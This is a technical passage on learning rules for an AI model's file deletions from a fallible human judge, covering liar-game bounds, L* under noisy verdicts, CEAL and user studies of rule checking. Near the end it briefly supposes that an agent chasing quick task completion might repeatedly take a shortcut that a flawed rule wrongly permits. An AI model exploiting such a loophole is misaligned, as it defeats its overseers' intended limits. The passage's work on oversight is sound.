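The loop can only produce the second kind of failure. Each question separates two rules still on the list, so one of them survives either verdict. The learner could detect a mistake only by asking about a trace on which all the remaining rules agree and getting a verdict that contradicts them. A learner designed to save questions never asks about such traces, because a reliable judge's verdict would eliminate no rules. After the wrong verdict on cd, for example, the loop stops without asking about cdcd, which would expose the error because the judge permits it and C forbids it.

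Roy and Huang's learner uses some questions of this kind, in its initial random sample and in an optional random test of the finished rule. But a wrong verdict in the initial sample may not empty the list. If no short formula fits the sample, the learner tries longer ones, and it reports failure only if no formula within its length limit fits. It might therefore return a needlessly complicated formula that treats the judge's mistake as a real exception.

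A list can also become empty when every answer is correct. Suppose the judge's rule is "never more deletions than confirmations so far". She permits cd, which removes C, and forbids cdd, which removes B. If the learner then asked about ccdd, she would permit it, which removes A. The list would then be empty because her rule was never on it. A learner with an empty list therefore can't tell whether to doubt an answer or its own set of candidates.

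How easily people notice a wrong surviving rule depends on whether it forbids too much or too little. If the learner returns C, the assistant refuses to delete anything and its users will soon complain. If the judge had correctly permitted cd but then wrongly permitted cdd, the learner would have returned B, and people might not have noticed until the assistant had deleted a file that someone wanted to keep.

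### Allowing each rule a few contradictions

The learner can protect the target by waiting to delete a rule until more than $k$ answers have contradicted it. If the judge makes at most $k$ mistakes, the learner never deletes the target and can stop once only one rule is left.

Mathematicians have studied this idea as a guessing game. One player thinks of a number and the other asks yes-or-no questions, some of which may get false answers. Pelc (2002), in *Searching games with errors*, traces the game to Alfréd Rényi, who described a version with random errors in 1961, and to Stanisław Ulam. In his autobiography, Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the other player may lie once or twice. Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, state that if one lie is allowed, the questioner is finished when exactly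 one number fits all but at most one of the answers.

Here is the earlier example again with $k = 1$. The judge holds A and wrongly forbids cd. The last three columns show how many answers have contradicted each rule.

| Trace | Verdict | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cd | forbidden (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cdd | forbidden | 1 | 2, deleted | 0 |
| cdcd | permitted | 1 | | 1 |
| ccd | permitted | 1 | | 2, deleted |

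The learner finds A in four questions. It can also identify the mistake, because cd is the only trace on which the verdict disagrees with A. A formula in Pelc's survey gives a worst case of five questions for three candidates and at most one error, compared with two when every answer is correct. Traces that separate the rules as cd and cdd do are enough to achieve this.

For larger lists, one can find a lower limit on the number of questions by counting possible answer sequences. There are $2^n$ sequences of $n$ yes-or-no answers. For each candidate rule, a judge who holds it and makes at most $k$ mistakes could produce $\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}$ different sequences, one for each way of placing the mistakes. If the learner is to identify the rule with certainty, no sequence can belong to two rules. With $M$ candidates, this gives

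$$M \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i} \le 2^n$$

For a million candidates and one error, the smallest $n$ that satisfies this is 25, and Pelc proved that 25 questions are enough.

The learner can use the same count to choose its next question. With $q$ questions left and $k = 1$, a rule that no answer has contradicted accounts for $q + 1$ possible sequences, while a rule with one contradiction accounts for only one. A good question splits the total number of sequences evenly between the two possible verdicts, which often differs from splitting the rules evenly.

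Rivest, Meyer and colleagues, in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, used this method to show that the number of questions needed in the worst case is

$$\log_2 M + k\log_2\log_2 M + O(k\log_2 k)$$

The last term grows no faster than a constant times $k\log_2 k$. For a million candidates, $\log_2\log_2 M$ is about 4.3, so each of the first few errors should add around four questions. The exact numbers in Pelc's survey are close to this: 20 questions for no errors, 25 for one, 29 for two and 33 for three.

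Rivest and colleagues found that limiting the judge to one kind of mistake, such as missing violations but never imagining them, hardly reduces the number of questions needed. When only the "no" answers can be wrong, the bound stays the same. Pelc reports that for a single error, when the number of candidates is a power of two, the saving is only one or two questions.

These numbers apply if the learner can split the candidates almost any way it likes, which questions about traces may not allow. In Angluin's example, exactly one sequence is forbidden, and each answer of "permitted" counts against only one candidate. The learner may then need $k + 1$ such answers for every candidate but one, which takes at least $(k+1)(M-1)$ questions. With a million candidates and $k = 1$, that is nearly two million questions instead of 25.

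### When errors grow with the number of questions

Rivest and colleagues explicitly leave out the case where the limit on errors depends on the number of questions. Pelc thinks this case may be more realistic, and it seems to describe a human judge better, since a judge keeps making mistakes as the questions continue.

With a fixed $k$, the target eventually exceeds its allowance if the questions continue. At a 5% error rate, a judge makes at most one mistake in 25 answers with probability 0.64, but in 100 answers with probability only 0.04. Raising $k$ helps, but it also means asking more questions, which gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. For a million candidates and independent errors at 5%:

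| Errors allowed ($k$) | Questions needed | Chance the judge stays within $k$ errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 36% |
| 1 | 25 | 64% |
| 2 | 29 | 82% |
| 3 | 33 | 92% |
| 4 | 36 | 97% |

So at this error rate, a learner could choose $k = 4$ in advance and be fairly safe, but it would have to ask 16 extra questions. At higher error rates, the allowance has to be much larger. Pelc reports that for a million candidates and $k \ge 9$, the number of questions needed is exactly $3k + 26$, so each extra error the learner allows for requires three more questions. If up to a fifth of the answers may be wrong, 65 questions are enough, because a fifth of 65 is 13 and $3 \times 13 + 26 = 65$. If up to 30% may be wrong, 260 are enough. If up to a third may be wrong, no number of questions is enough, because every three extra questions allow one more error, which requires another three questions.

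*Three Thresholds for a Liar* (Spencer and Winkler, 1992) studies a player who may lie in up to a fixed fraction $r$ of the answers. With five or more candidates, a learner that chooses each question after seeing the previous answers can always succeed if $r < 1/3$, but no strategy guarantees success if $r \ge 1/3$. If the learner has to choose all its questions in advance, the limit drops to one quarter for large lists of candidates. *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) restates these results from an earlier preprint.

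The learner can also let the allowance grow as it asks more questions. Dhagat and colleagues describe a strategy that deletes a rule after $q$ answers only if more than $rq$ of them have contradicted it. This works for any $r$ below one half, but only if the fraction of wrong answers never exceeds $r$, starting from the first question. With $r = 1/4$, the first three answers must all be correct, and a judge with a 5% error rate would get at least one of them wrong 14% of the time. Random errors have no strict upper limit, so any method of deleting rules will sometimes delete the target. A learner that gives contradicted rules less weight instead of deleting them avoids this problem.

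Allowing contradictions also doesn't help if the errors are concentrated on the questions that distinguish the candidates. Suppose the judge holds A but checks only the first deletion in each trace. She permits cdd, ccdd and cddd, and each answer contradicts A and agrees with B. If the learner allows $k = 1$ contradiction, it eliminates A after the second answer and keeps B. Pelc discusses a version of the game for errors that repeat like this, in which the learner may not split the candidates the same way twice. The learner can then find the right one of $M$ candidates despite $k$ errors only if $k < 2^{M-3}$, so with three candidates it can't tolerate even one error.

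## What contradictory answers do to the L* algorithm

L* builds an automaton from the verdicts and adds a state whenever they don't fit the current one. Because it doesn't start with a list of rules and cross them off, as an elimination learner does, a wrong verdict never leaves it without a rule. But a wrong verdict can make the automaton wrong, much too large, or both.

### How L* learns rule A

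L* records verdicts in an observation table. Each row stands for a trace, each column stands for an ending, and each cell holds the verdict on the trace followed by the ending. For example, the cell in row cd and column d holds the verdict on cdd. If two rows have the same verdicts in every column, L* treats their traces as leading to the same state, because no ending tried so far distinguishes them.

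The main rows supply the states. The learner also keeps a row for each main row extended by one event, to find out where each event leads. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) calls these extra rows the frontier in its 2026 account of L*. In the version of the algorithm in Kyoto University's lecture slides *Learning with Queries*, the table has to pass two checks before L* proposes a rule:

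- Closedness: every frontier row matches some main row. If one doesn't, an event leads to a state that the automaton lacks, and L* turns that frontier row into a main row.
- Consistency: if two main rows match, they still match after the same event is added to both. If they don't, L* has merged two situations that differ, and it adds a column that separates them.

Here is a run with a judge who holds rule A and makes no mistakes.

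1. L* starts with the empty trace as its only main row and "nothing added" as its only column. The judge permits the empty trace and c, and forbids d. No main row matches d, so L* makes d a main row and asks about dc and dd, which she forbids.
2. The table now passes both checks. It has one permitted state and one forbidden state, and any deletion leads to the forbidden state for good. This is rule C, "never delete", and L* proposes it.
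3. The judge says no and gives cd as a counterexample. L* adds c and cd to the main rows. The empty trace and c have matching rows, since she permits both, but adding d to each gives d, which she forbids, and cd, which she permits. The table is inconsistent, so L* adds a column for the ending d.
4. L* fills in the new cells and checks the table again.

| Row | Nothing added | d added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
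| empty trace | permitted | forbidden | no confirmation in force |
| d | forbidden | forbidden | violated |
| c | permitted | permitted | confirmation in force |
| cd | permitted | forbidden | no confirmation in force |
| cc (frontier) | permitted | permitted | confirmation in force |
| cdc (frontier) | permitted | permitted | confirmation in force |
| dc (frontier) | forbidden | forbidden | violated |
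| dd (frontier) | forbidden | forbidden | violated |
| cdd (frontier) | forbidden | forbidden | violated |

The nine rows contain only three patterns, one for each state of rule A. The frontier gives the transitions. For example, deleting while a confirmation is in force leads from row c to row cd, which has the pattern for "no confirmation in force". L* proposes this automaton and the judge accepts it. The run took two equivalence queries and verdicts on 14 traces, one of which came with the counterexample.

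Other versions of L* need fewer verdicts. The one in the University of Oxford's notes adds one row and one column to its table from each counterexample, and would need only 11 verdicts here. It never needs a verdict on cddd, so cdd is the only trace in its table on which A and B disagree.

### The same run with other verdicts

In the table below, the judge gives different answers for a few traces. She answers everything else as before and never names one of those traces as a counterexample.

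| Change | Rule L* ends with | States |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | 3 |
| She permits cdd and cddd | B | 3 |
| She allows two deletions after each confirmation | A limit of two per confirmation | 4 |
| She permits dd by mistake | A, with an exception for dd | 6 |
| She permits cdd by mistake, but not cddd | A, with an exception for cdd | 7 |

If the judge permits both cdd and cddd, the row for cd matches the row for c. L* then proposes rule B, under which a confirmation stays in force after a deletion. This automaton is as small as the correct one, so its size doesn't reveal the error.

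If the judge permits cdd and forbids cddd, the rows for c and cd still match, but the rows reached by one more deletion differ, so L* has to add a column for the ending dd. If she allows two deletions after every confirmation, the result is a four-state automaton that tracks whether two, one or no deletions remain. In general, a limit of $k$ deletions needs $k + 2$ states. If a judge means "a reasonable number of files" and happens to draw the line at 40, L* therefore learns a 42-state automaton in which her vague limit has become an exact one.

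Suppose instead that her limit varies, so that her verdict on each long run of deletions depends on her mood when she first saw it. Any automaton L* proposes may get another trace wrong, and L* then adds states to account for it. L* makes at most as many equivalence queries as the smallest automaton for the rule has states, but here there may be no such automaton, and then L* is not guaranteed to stop.

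The mistake about dd shows how one wrong answer can add states to an automaton. The judge forbids d and then permits dd, so the first rule L* proposes forbids any trace with an odd number of deletions. She gives cd as a counterexample, and L* proposes an automaton with five states. This automaton treats dd like a trace with nothing wrong in it, so it also permits ddc. She points this out, and L* adds a sixth state. It has now learned rule A with dd as the only exception.

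To make an exception for one trace, an automaton has to track whether the events read so far match the start of that trace. For a trace of $\ell$ events, this takes at most $\ell + 1$ extra states, so at most three for dd and four for cdd. One wrong answer about a log of 50 events could add 51 states to a rule that needs three. A judge who consistently checks only the first deletion makes far more mistakes, but they fit rule B and add no states. An oversized automaton therefore suggests scattered errors, but errors that follow a simple pattern can leave the automaton small.

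### How much noise the algorithm can take

Ye and colleagues measured these effects on random automata with between 20 and 60 states. They replaced each equivalence query with verdicts on random traces, which averaged 99 events, and used a more economical relative of L*. They added noise in several ways:

- Flipped verdicts: the answer for each trace is wrong with probability $p$.
- Misread events: each event in a trace may turn into another before the automaton classifies it.
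- A running count: each event adds to or subtracts from a total, and the noisy device accepts every trace that ends with a total of zero or less, whatever the original rule says about it.

The score for each run is the share of traces that the noisy answers got wrong divided by the share that the learned automaton got wrong. A score above 1 means learning removed some of the noise. For flipped verdicts, the results depended heavily on the error rate.

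| Flipped verdicts | Traces the learned automaton got wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.07 |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.11 |
| 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.75 |
| 0.15% | 0.027% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 15.8 |

The algorithm copes with random noise only when errors are very rare. When one verdict in a thousand was wrong, learning removed almost all of the noise, but when one in a hundred was wrong, it made errors about twelve times as common. Misread events had a similar threshold, between 0.1% and 0.5% of traces. Shorter traces seem to help at the higher error rates. With traces averaging nine events, the score at 0.5% was 0.97, close to breaking even.

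With the running count, the score stayed below 1 at every noise level, from 0.48 when the noisy answers were wrong on about 1.2% of traces to about 0.7 when they were wrong on far less than 0.1%. At error rates around 1%, patterned noise did much less harm than flipped verdicts, roughly doubling the share of wrong verdicts. But unlike with flipped verdicts, the learner can't filter out patterned errors even when they are rarer.

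The random tests help explain why flipped verdicts do so much damage. The number of traces in each test rises as learning goes on. In round $r$, counting from zero, it is

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln(1/\delta) + (r+1)\ln 2}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the learner will tolerate and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Ye and colleagues set both to 0.005. Suppose the learner has found exactly the right automaton, with 40 states, after 40 rounds. It then tests it on up to 6,600 random traces. Even if only one verdict in a thousand is wrong, about seven of them will contradict the right automaton, and the chance that none does is about 0.1%. The learner takes the contradiction as a counterexample and goes on adding states.

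Most runs ended only because Ye and colleagues stopped them after 250 rounds, and the learned automata had about twice as many states as the originals on average. In a batch of 60 automata, the learned versions averaged 67 states when 0.1% of verdicts were flipped and 183 when 1% were. They also tried saving the automaton every ten rounds and returning the smallest one that nearly agreed with the last. This cut the size by about a third when noise was rare enough for learning to work, but made almost no difference at 1%.

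A human judge's mistakes would cause the same problem after far fewer questions. If she is wrong 5% of the time and the learner checks a proposed rule on 100 random traces, a correct rule passes with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%.

### Does structure explain the difference?

Ye and colleagues explain their results by how much structure the noisy answers have. Take any fixed rule and ask how likely it is that randomly flipped verdicts agree with it on $n$ traces. The probability is at most

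$$\max(p,\,1-p)^n$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows. There are only countably many computer programs, so with probability 1 no program at all can reproduce the flipped verdicts on every trace, and certainly no finite automaton can. A running count is different, because a short program can reproduce it. Ye and colleagues conclude that the algorithm works better the less structure the noisy device has.

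This can't be the whole explanation, because the proof works for any $p$ between 0 and 1, including 1%, where learning made things much worse, as well as 0.1%. But the researchers have some direct evidence that the structure of the noise matters. For certain automata, misread events may not produce unstructured noise. In the extreme case, a rule depends only on a trace's length, so misreading an event has no effect. When errors affected between 0.05% and 0.1% of traces, automata that met the researchers' condition for unstructured noise had an average score of 11.1, compared with 1.2 for those that didn't.

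Human judges probably make all of these errors. Flipped verdicts resemble momentary lapses that the judge then sticks to, since the noisy device in these experiments always repeated its answer. Misread events resemble the mistakes of someone skimming a log, which become more likely as the trace gets longer. The running count resembles a judge roughly balancing confirmations against deletions. She would permit ccdd, which rule A forbids, because two confirmations seem to cover two deletions. She might even permit dc, as if the user had approved the deletion afterwards.

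Fixed wording and habits such as checking only the first deletion are most like the running count, because they push many verdicts in the same direction. Wavering over close calls is harder to classify, because it varies when the question is repeated and is concentrated on traces near the judge's dividing line, whereas flipped verdicts fall evenly on easy and hard traces. Even on the clear pairs in the kidney study, people wavered more often than about 0.25% of the time, the rate at which the learner stopped removing noise. However, one-off lapses would be easier to correct than the persistent flips in these experiments.

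A fourth experiment comes closer to a judge with no settled view. Ye and colleagues took automata that reject every trace beginning with a particular sequence, as a hospital protocol might, and had the noisy device accept each of those traces with probability one half. They report that the learned automata were only 1.2 to 1.3 times closer to the original automata than to versions that accepted all of those traces.

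### Changing an answer without starting again

All of these experiments used answers that never changed. A real judge may permit cdd and cddd, then see rule B proposed and realise that she should have forbidden cdd. L* has no procedure for revising an answer. If it replaces only the verdict on cdd, the old verdict on cddd stays in its table, so a forbidden trace becomes permitted after one more deletion. L* then creates a new state to fit these verdicts. The alternative is to throw away the table and ask every question again.

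Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, propose storing the answers outside the learner. Their system, CEAL, puts a component called the Reviser between the learner and whatever it is learning about. The Reviser keeps every observation in a tree, in which traces with the same beginning share a branch. It works as follows:

1. The learner sends its question to the Reviser, which answers from the tree if it can and otherwise runs a new test.
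2. If the new answer contradicts the tree, the Reviser decides which observation to keep and removes whatever conflicts with it.
3. The Reviser then tells the learner to restart. The learner rebuilds its automaton from the answers still in the tree, without repeating those tests.
4. When the learner proposes an automaton, the Reviser checks it against the tree first and runs new tests only if it finds no counterexample there.

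CEAL learns Mealy machines, which give an output after every event instead of one verdict at the end. So in the deletion example, the stored observation for cddd would include a verdict on cdd. When the judge changes her mind about cdd, the Reviser would remove both observations from the tree because they conflict with her new answer. The learner might then need only one more verdict, on cddd, to learn rule A.

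This suggests asking judges to mark the first event that breaks the rule, instead of giving a verdict on the whole trace. Judges would then also recheck the shorter beginnings of every long trace. This would also prevent the strange exception for dd, since a judge who marks the first deletion as a violation can't permit the trace after the second. A learner can get part of this benefit from ordinary verdicts if it assumes that later events never undo a violation, because it can then immediately flag "d forbidden, dd permitted" as a contradiction. But this assumption would be wrong for rules under which a later event can make up for an earlier one.

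### What the tests of CEAL found

Ferreira and colleagues tested CEAL on 36 Mealy machines modelled on real systems, with 4 to 66 states and 7 to 22 kinds of input. They simulated noise by randomly replacing symbols in the inputs or the outputs. They compared CEAL with the usual method, in which the learner repeats each question and takes a vote. Both methods repeated each question at least 5, 10 or 20 times, depending on the setting, and accepted an answer once 80% of the repetitions agreed. If agreement never reached 80%, both took the majority answer after 10, 20 or 30 repetitions.

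In more than 18,000 experiments of 100 runs each, CEAL ended with the correct machine 95.5% of the time and the usual method 79.5% of the time. When Ferreira and colleagues compared the best settings for each method, CEAL succeeded at least as often in every case, and in 70% of cases it either succeeded more often or succeeded equally often with fewer tests. Much of the advantage came from needing fewer repetitions, because CEAL can let some wrong answers reach the learner and correct them later, while the usual method has to keep them all out.

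It is unclear how noisy these tests were. The description of the experiments gives the probability of noise in each symbol as 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, but the results give the same numbers as percentages. Noise would affect 65% of ten-symbol traces at a probability of 0.1, but only 1% at 0.1%. The success rates would be impressive at the higher noise level and much less so at the lower one.

No people took part in the tests, and the method as tested would not suit human judges, because a run could use up to 10 million queries and a judge would notice if she saw the same trace 20 times. CEAL is useful for human judges in that their earlier answers aren't wasted when they change their minds. The noise in the tests was also random, so the results don't show how CEAL handles errors that follow a pattern.

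### Trusting the newest answer or the most common one

Ferreira and colleagues describe two policies for resolving conflicting answers. "Most recent" keeps the newest answer, and "most frequent" keeps the answer given most often. Which policy works better depends on why the answers differ. If the judge's standard has drifted, the newest answer is the best guide to what she thinks now, but the most common answer is usually better if she made a one-off mistake.

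Suppose the judge permits the string cdd three times and then forbids it. The learner will record cdd as forbidden if it keeps the most recent answer, but as permitted if it keeps the most frequent one. It can't tell from four verdicts whether the judge changed her mind or made a mistake, so it has to choose a policy partly on other grounds, such as whether a law or an office guideline has changed.

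Each policy works badly when its assumption about the judge is wrong. If a judge makes independent errors 5% of the time, "most recent" leaves the stored answer wrong 5% of the time however often the learner asks, because one lapse can replace any number of correct answers. "Most frequent" becomes more accurate with repetition, but it adapts slowly when the judge's standard changes. If a tax expert allowed a chain of royalty payments ten times before the law changed, ten verdicts of "forbidden" would be needed to reverse the stored answer, since Ferreira and colleagues break ties in favour of the newer one. Counting only recent verdicts would be a compromise, but choosing how far back to count requires a guess about how fast the standard changes.

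The experiments tested only part of this. CEAL always used "most recent" to update its tree. To limit the effect of noise, it then returned the automaton the learner had proposed most often during the run, not the last one. Ferreira and colleagues leave "most frequent" updates and systems that actually change during learning to future work. The 95.5% is therefore evidence about noise, and CEAL's usefulness against drift is plausible but untested.

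### Errors that never cause a conflict

CEAL cannot correct a mistake that a judge makes every time, because her answers never contradict one another. In principle, a learner can still detect some persistent errors by comparing different traces. In *Learning Fallible Deterministic Finite Automata*, Ron and Rubinfeld (1995) consider an expert who answers every question and is often wrong, but gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated. Their efficient algorithm uses the structure of the automaton to correct most of the wrong answers, for any fixed error rate below one half. L*'s collapse at 1% is therefore a weakness of the algorithm, not a limit on what membership queries can achieve.

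However, their result requires the errors to be independent from one trace to the next, and they measure success on traces drawn uniformly at random. A judge who checks only the first deletion violates the independence condition because all her errors have the same cause.

More recent work has also changed what L* can accept as an answer. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) lets the teacher answer "unknown" and leaves that cell of the table blank. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses persistent errors. Its algorithm, CAPAL, adds two components to the L* loop and is intended for cases where a language model has to turn ambiguous instructions into a precise rule.

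CAPAL still requires every counterexample to be valid. This is a reasonable assumption if a program can check the proposed rule against a reliable reference. With a human judge, CAPAL allows for mistakes in judging one trace but not in the harder task of finding where a whole rule goes wrong. A judge who believes she holds A but overlooks second deletions might accept rule B when L* proposes it, and the algorithm would then have no counterexample to reveal the error.

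## Asking people whether a rule is right or complete

L* stops as soon as the judge accepts a proposed rule, so no later answer can correct a mistaken "yes". A mistaken "no" does less damage because, unlike a "yes", it has to come with a counterexample trace that the learner can check. The learner can ask the judge for a fresh verdict on that trace, without mentioning the proposed rule, and she may notice her mistake.

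To answer a membership query, the judge reads one trace, but to answer an equivalence query she has to consider every possible trace and write down one on which the proposed rule differs from her own standard, if there is one. In the deletion example, there are 2,047 traces of up to ten events, and rules A and B disagree on 792 of them, but nobody shows her any of these. If she holds A and the learner proposes B, she has to think of a second deletion herself.

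A completeness query is easier in one respect, because the judge can ignore any unnecessary prohibitions on the list. However, she has to notice a missing prohibition without any wording to disagree with. For example, "No deletion before the first confirmation" is correct but incomplete under rule A, and nothing in it draws her attention to the second file.

### Checking rules for a game

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people something very close to a completeness query. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a rule that limited how the blue team could move. The rule was supposed to forbid losing plans, so participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win the game for blue. They could answer that the rule was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because it let blue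 lose. Each person judged 30 cases.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would score 33%, but half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, which is higher than the participants' average.

Participants erred mostly by approving invalid rules. They judged valid rules correctly significantly more often than not, but misjudged most of the rules that let blue lose, also by a significant margin. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right. The 13 who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) scored somewhat higher, but their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

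The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements with time limits, so part of the difficulty could come from reading them. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied this using linear temporal logic, a simpler relative. They asked students and researchers to judge whether a trace satisfied a formula, and to translate formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

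| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 later students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one trace: answers showing a misconception | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Formula into English: wrong answers | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula: wrong answers | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The first row adds up the misconceptions Greenman and colleagues identified, so it may miss other mistakes. Even so, people seem to have had much less trouble with single traces than with whole rules, which supports building a learner around membership queries. But these participants were applying a formula someone gave them, and a judge who applies her own standard could do better or worse.

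A common misreading could lead a judge to approve a formula that does not mean what she wants. In this logic, "no deletion until a confirmation" requires that a confirmation eventually happens, so an assistant that never asks for confirmation and never deletes anything breaks the rule. Half of the first group of students and nine of the 11 later students left out this requirement when they translated formulas into English.

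### Missing branches and friendly examples

Training in logic would not necessarily help a judge notice an omission. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what is missing from a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Participants estimated what share of a car's failures to start belonged to each branch, including a catch-all for other problems. Some saw a tree with several major branches removed. They should have added the missing branches' entire share to the catch-all, but they added only a small part of it. The shortened list looked nearly complete to them, and a judge reading a list of prohibitions could easily have the same impression.

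In 1960, Peter Wason studied how people search for counterexamples. He told them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, then let them propose other triples and told them whether each one fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers. People tended to form a narrower idea, such as "goes up by two", and to test it with triples that fitted the idea, such as 8, 10, 12. Most announced at least one wrong rule. A judge who holds A and checks rule B in this way might try cd, ccd and cdcd. B correctly permits all three, so she would find nothing wrong.

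Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether people check rules better if they have to produce examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten rules in a similar grid game, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw paths for the blue player before answering. To call a rule valid, they had to draw three paths that obeyed it and won. To call it invalid, they had to draw one counterexample, a path that obeyed the rule and lost.

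| Group | Accuracy | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 |
| Drawing, software checks that each path obeys the rule | 67% | 40 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so drawing roughly doubled the time for little or no gain. These averages leave out eight people who stopped making an effort. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the rule.

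When the rule was invalid, participants who wrongly approved it had usually drawn more paths that obeyed it than those who correctly rejected it. This makes sense because three winning paths are often easy to find even when a losing one exists, and finding them doesn't rule out the losing one. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot "was trying to get tagged". Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for cases where a rule fails, or recruiting people who already do this for a living, such as lawyers and compliance officers. There is no evidence yet that either idea works for this task.

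### Plain language

Formulas can be hard to read, so Siu and colleagues showed participants some rules as formulas, some as decision trees and some as indented English text. Participants liked the English best, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 86 Python programmers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code stating something that should always be true of the function's output. A language model had written the assertions, and half of them were wrong. Most came with an English comment, which could be exact, too strict, too loose or wrong.

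The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Comments made no overall difference, but poor comments led to worse judgments than exact ones and made programmers more confident than no comment did (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99). If a learner uses a language model to explain its proposed rule, a fluent but inaccurate explanation could therefore be worse than none.

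These numbers show how little a "yes" may be worth. The programmers approved 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. If half of the proposed rules are right, an approved rule is right with probability

$$\frac{0.74}{0.74 + 0.51} \approx 0.59$$

A learner that improves its rule step by step proposes mostly wrong rules. If only one proposal in four is right, the probability that a rule the judge accepts is right falls to about 33%. The L* run for rule A had one wrong proposal and one right one, and a judge with these accuracy rates would answer both correctly only 36% of the time. A judge who holds A would probably do better than that with rule C, because it is obviously a bad fit for her, but rule B is not such an obviously bad fit.

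Kaufman and colleagues also asked people to rate how completely each assertion described its function, then compared the ratings with how many deliberately inserted bugs each assertion would catch. The rank correlation was 0.18, so people had only a weak sense of completeness. One of their examples is an assertion for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The assertion checks the list when the function returns "true" but checks nothing when it returns "false", so it is incomplete even though everything in it is relevant.

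### Showing people examples

Concrete examples could help more than explanations, because they turn part of the question back into membership queries. *STL Debugger*, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), generates example behaviours from a formula so that the formula's writer can see where it departs from what they meant. The researchers found it useful when formalising dangerous traffic scenarios, even though they had backgrounds in logic. This was their own experience rather than a controlled trial, so it doesn't show how often users would still miss a gap.

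Work on software specifications also suggests that testing a rule on specific cases helps catch errors. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) concludes that a good set of tests could greatly improve the reliability of formal conditions that language models write. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites one project in which specifications accepted by proof-checking software were often wrong in meaning, and another in which running specifications on cases caught errors that a language model acting as judge had missed. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven students completed more verification tasks, and did so faster, with an AI tool than without it. However, the tasks came with tests that only a correct specification could pass, so somebody had already worked out the right answers that a query learner is trying to get from its judge.

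A language model could also point out possible omissions directly. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people who read a model's critiques of text summaries noticed about 50% more flaws than people without them. This is encouraging because some of those flaws were omissions. But a reader can check a summary against the original text, while a judge who has never written down their standard has no such text to check against.

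### Random tests in place of the question

Angluin's substitute for an equivalence query is to ask the judge for verdicts on random traces, so the judge never has to look at the rule. The learner settles on a rule, draws $P$ traces independently from a chosen distribution, and accepts the rule only if every verdict agrees with it.

Suppose the rule is wrong on a fraction $e$ of traces from that distribution. One test agrees with the rule with probability $1 - e$, so all $P$ agree with probability

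$$(1-e)^P \le e^{-eP}$$

where the $e$ at the base on the right is the usual mathematical constant. If the rule's error is larger than $\ln(1/\delta)/P$, this probability is less than $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, either some test exposes the rule or its error is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{P}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, so 60 agreeing tests limit the error to about 5%, and 300 limit it to about 1%. The result holds however many rules the learner considered, but the learner must draw new traces after fixing its rule, because traces it used to build the rule would agree automatically.

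The bound limits the share of traces that the rule gets wrong, which can be tiny even when the rule misses every violation. Suppose one trace in 1,000 contains something forbidden. The rule "everything is permitted" is then wrong on 0.1% of traces and passes 300 tests with probability $0.999^{300}$, or about 74%. If it passes, the learner accepts a rule that forbids nothing, and the bound still holds because 0.1% is less than 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the learner would need about 3,000 verdicts, and for violations that occur once in 10,000 traces it would need about 30,000. No judge is likely to answer that many questions carefully.

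A low error rate on random traces is also weak evidence that the rule will work for an agent that pursues a goal. If the rule wrongly permits a shortcut, random actions might almost never lead to it, while an agent that has learned to finish tasks quickly might take it every day. The bound also gives every wrong trace the same weight, whether the loss is a holiday photo or a company archive.

### Wrong verdicts in the tests

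So far every test verdict has been right. Suppose instead that each verdict is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently and whatever the trace. A rule with true error $e$ then disagrees with the verdicts at the rate

$$q = \eta + (1-2\eta)e$$

If $\eta$ and $e$ are both below one half, $q$ is at least as large as $e$, so random mistakes don't make it easier for a bad rule to pass. The bound still holds when every test agrees. However, correct rules stop passing, as with L*.

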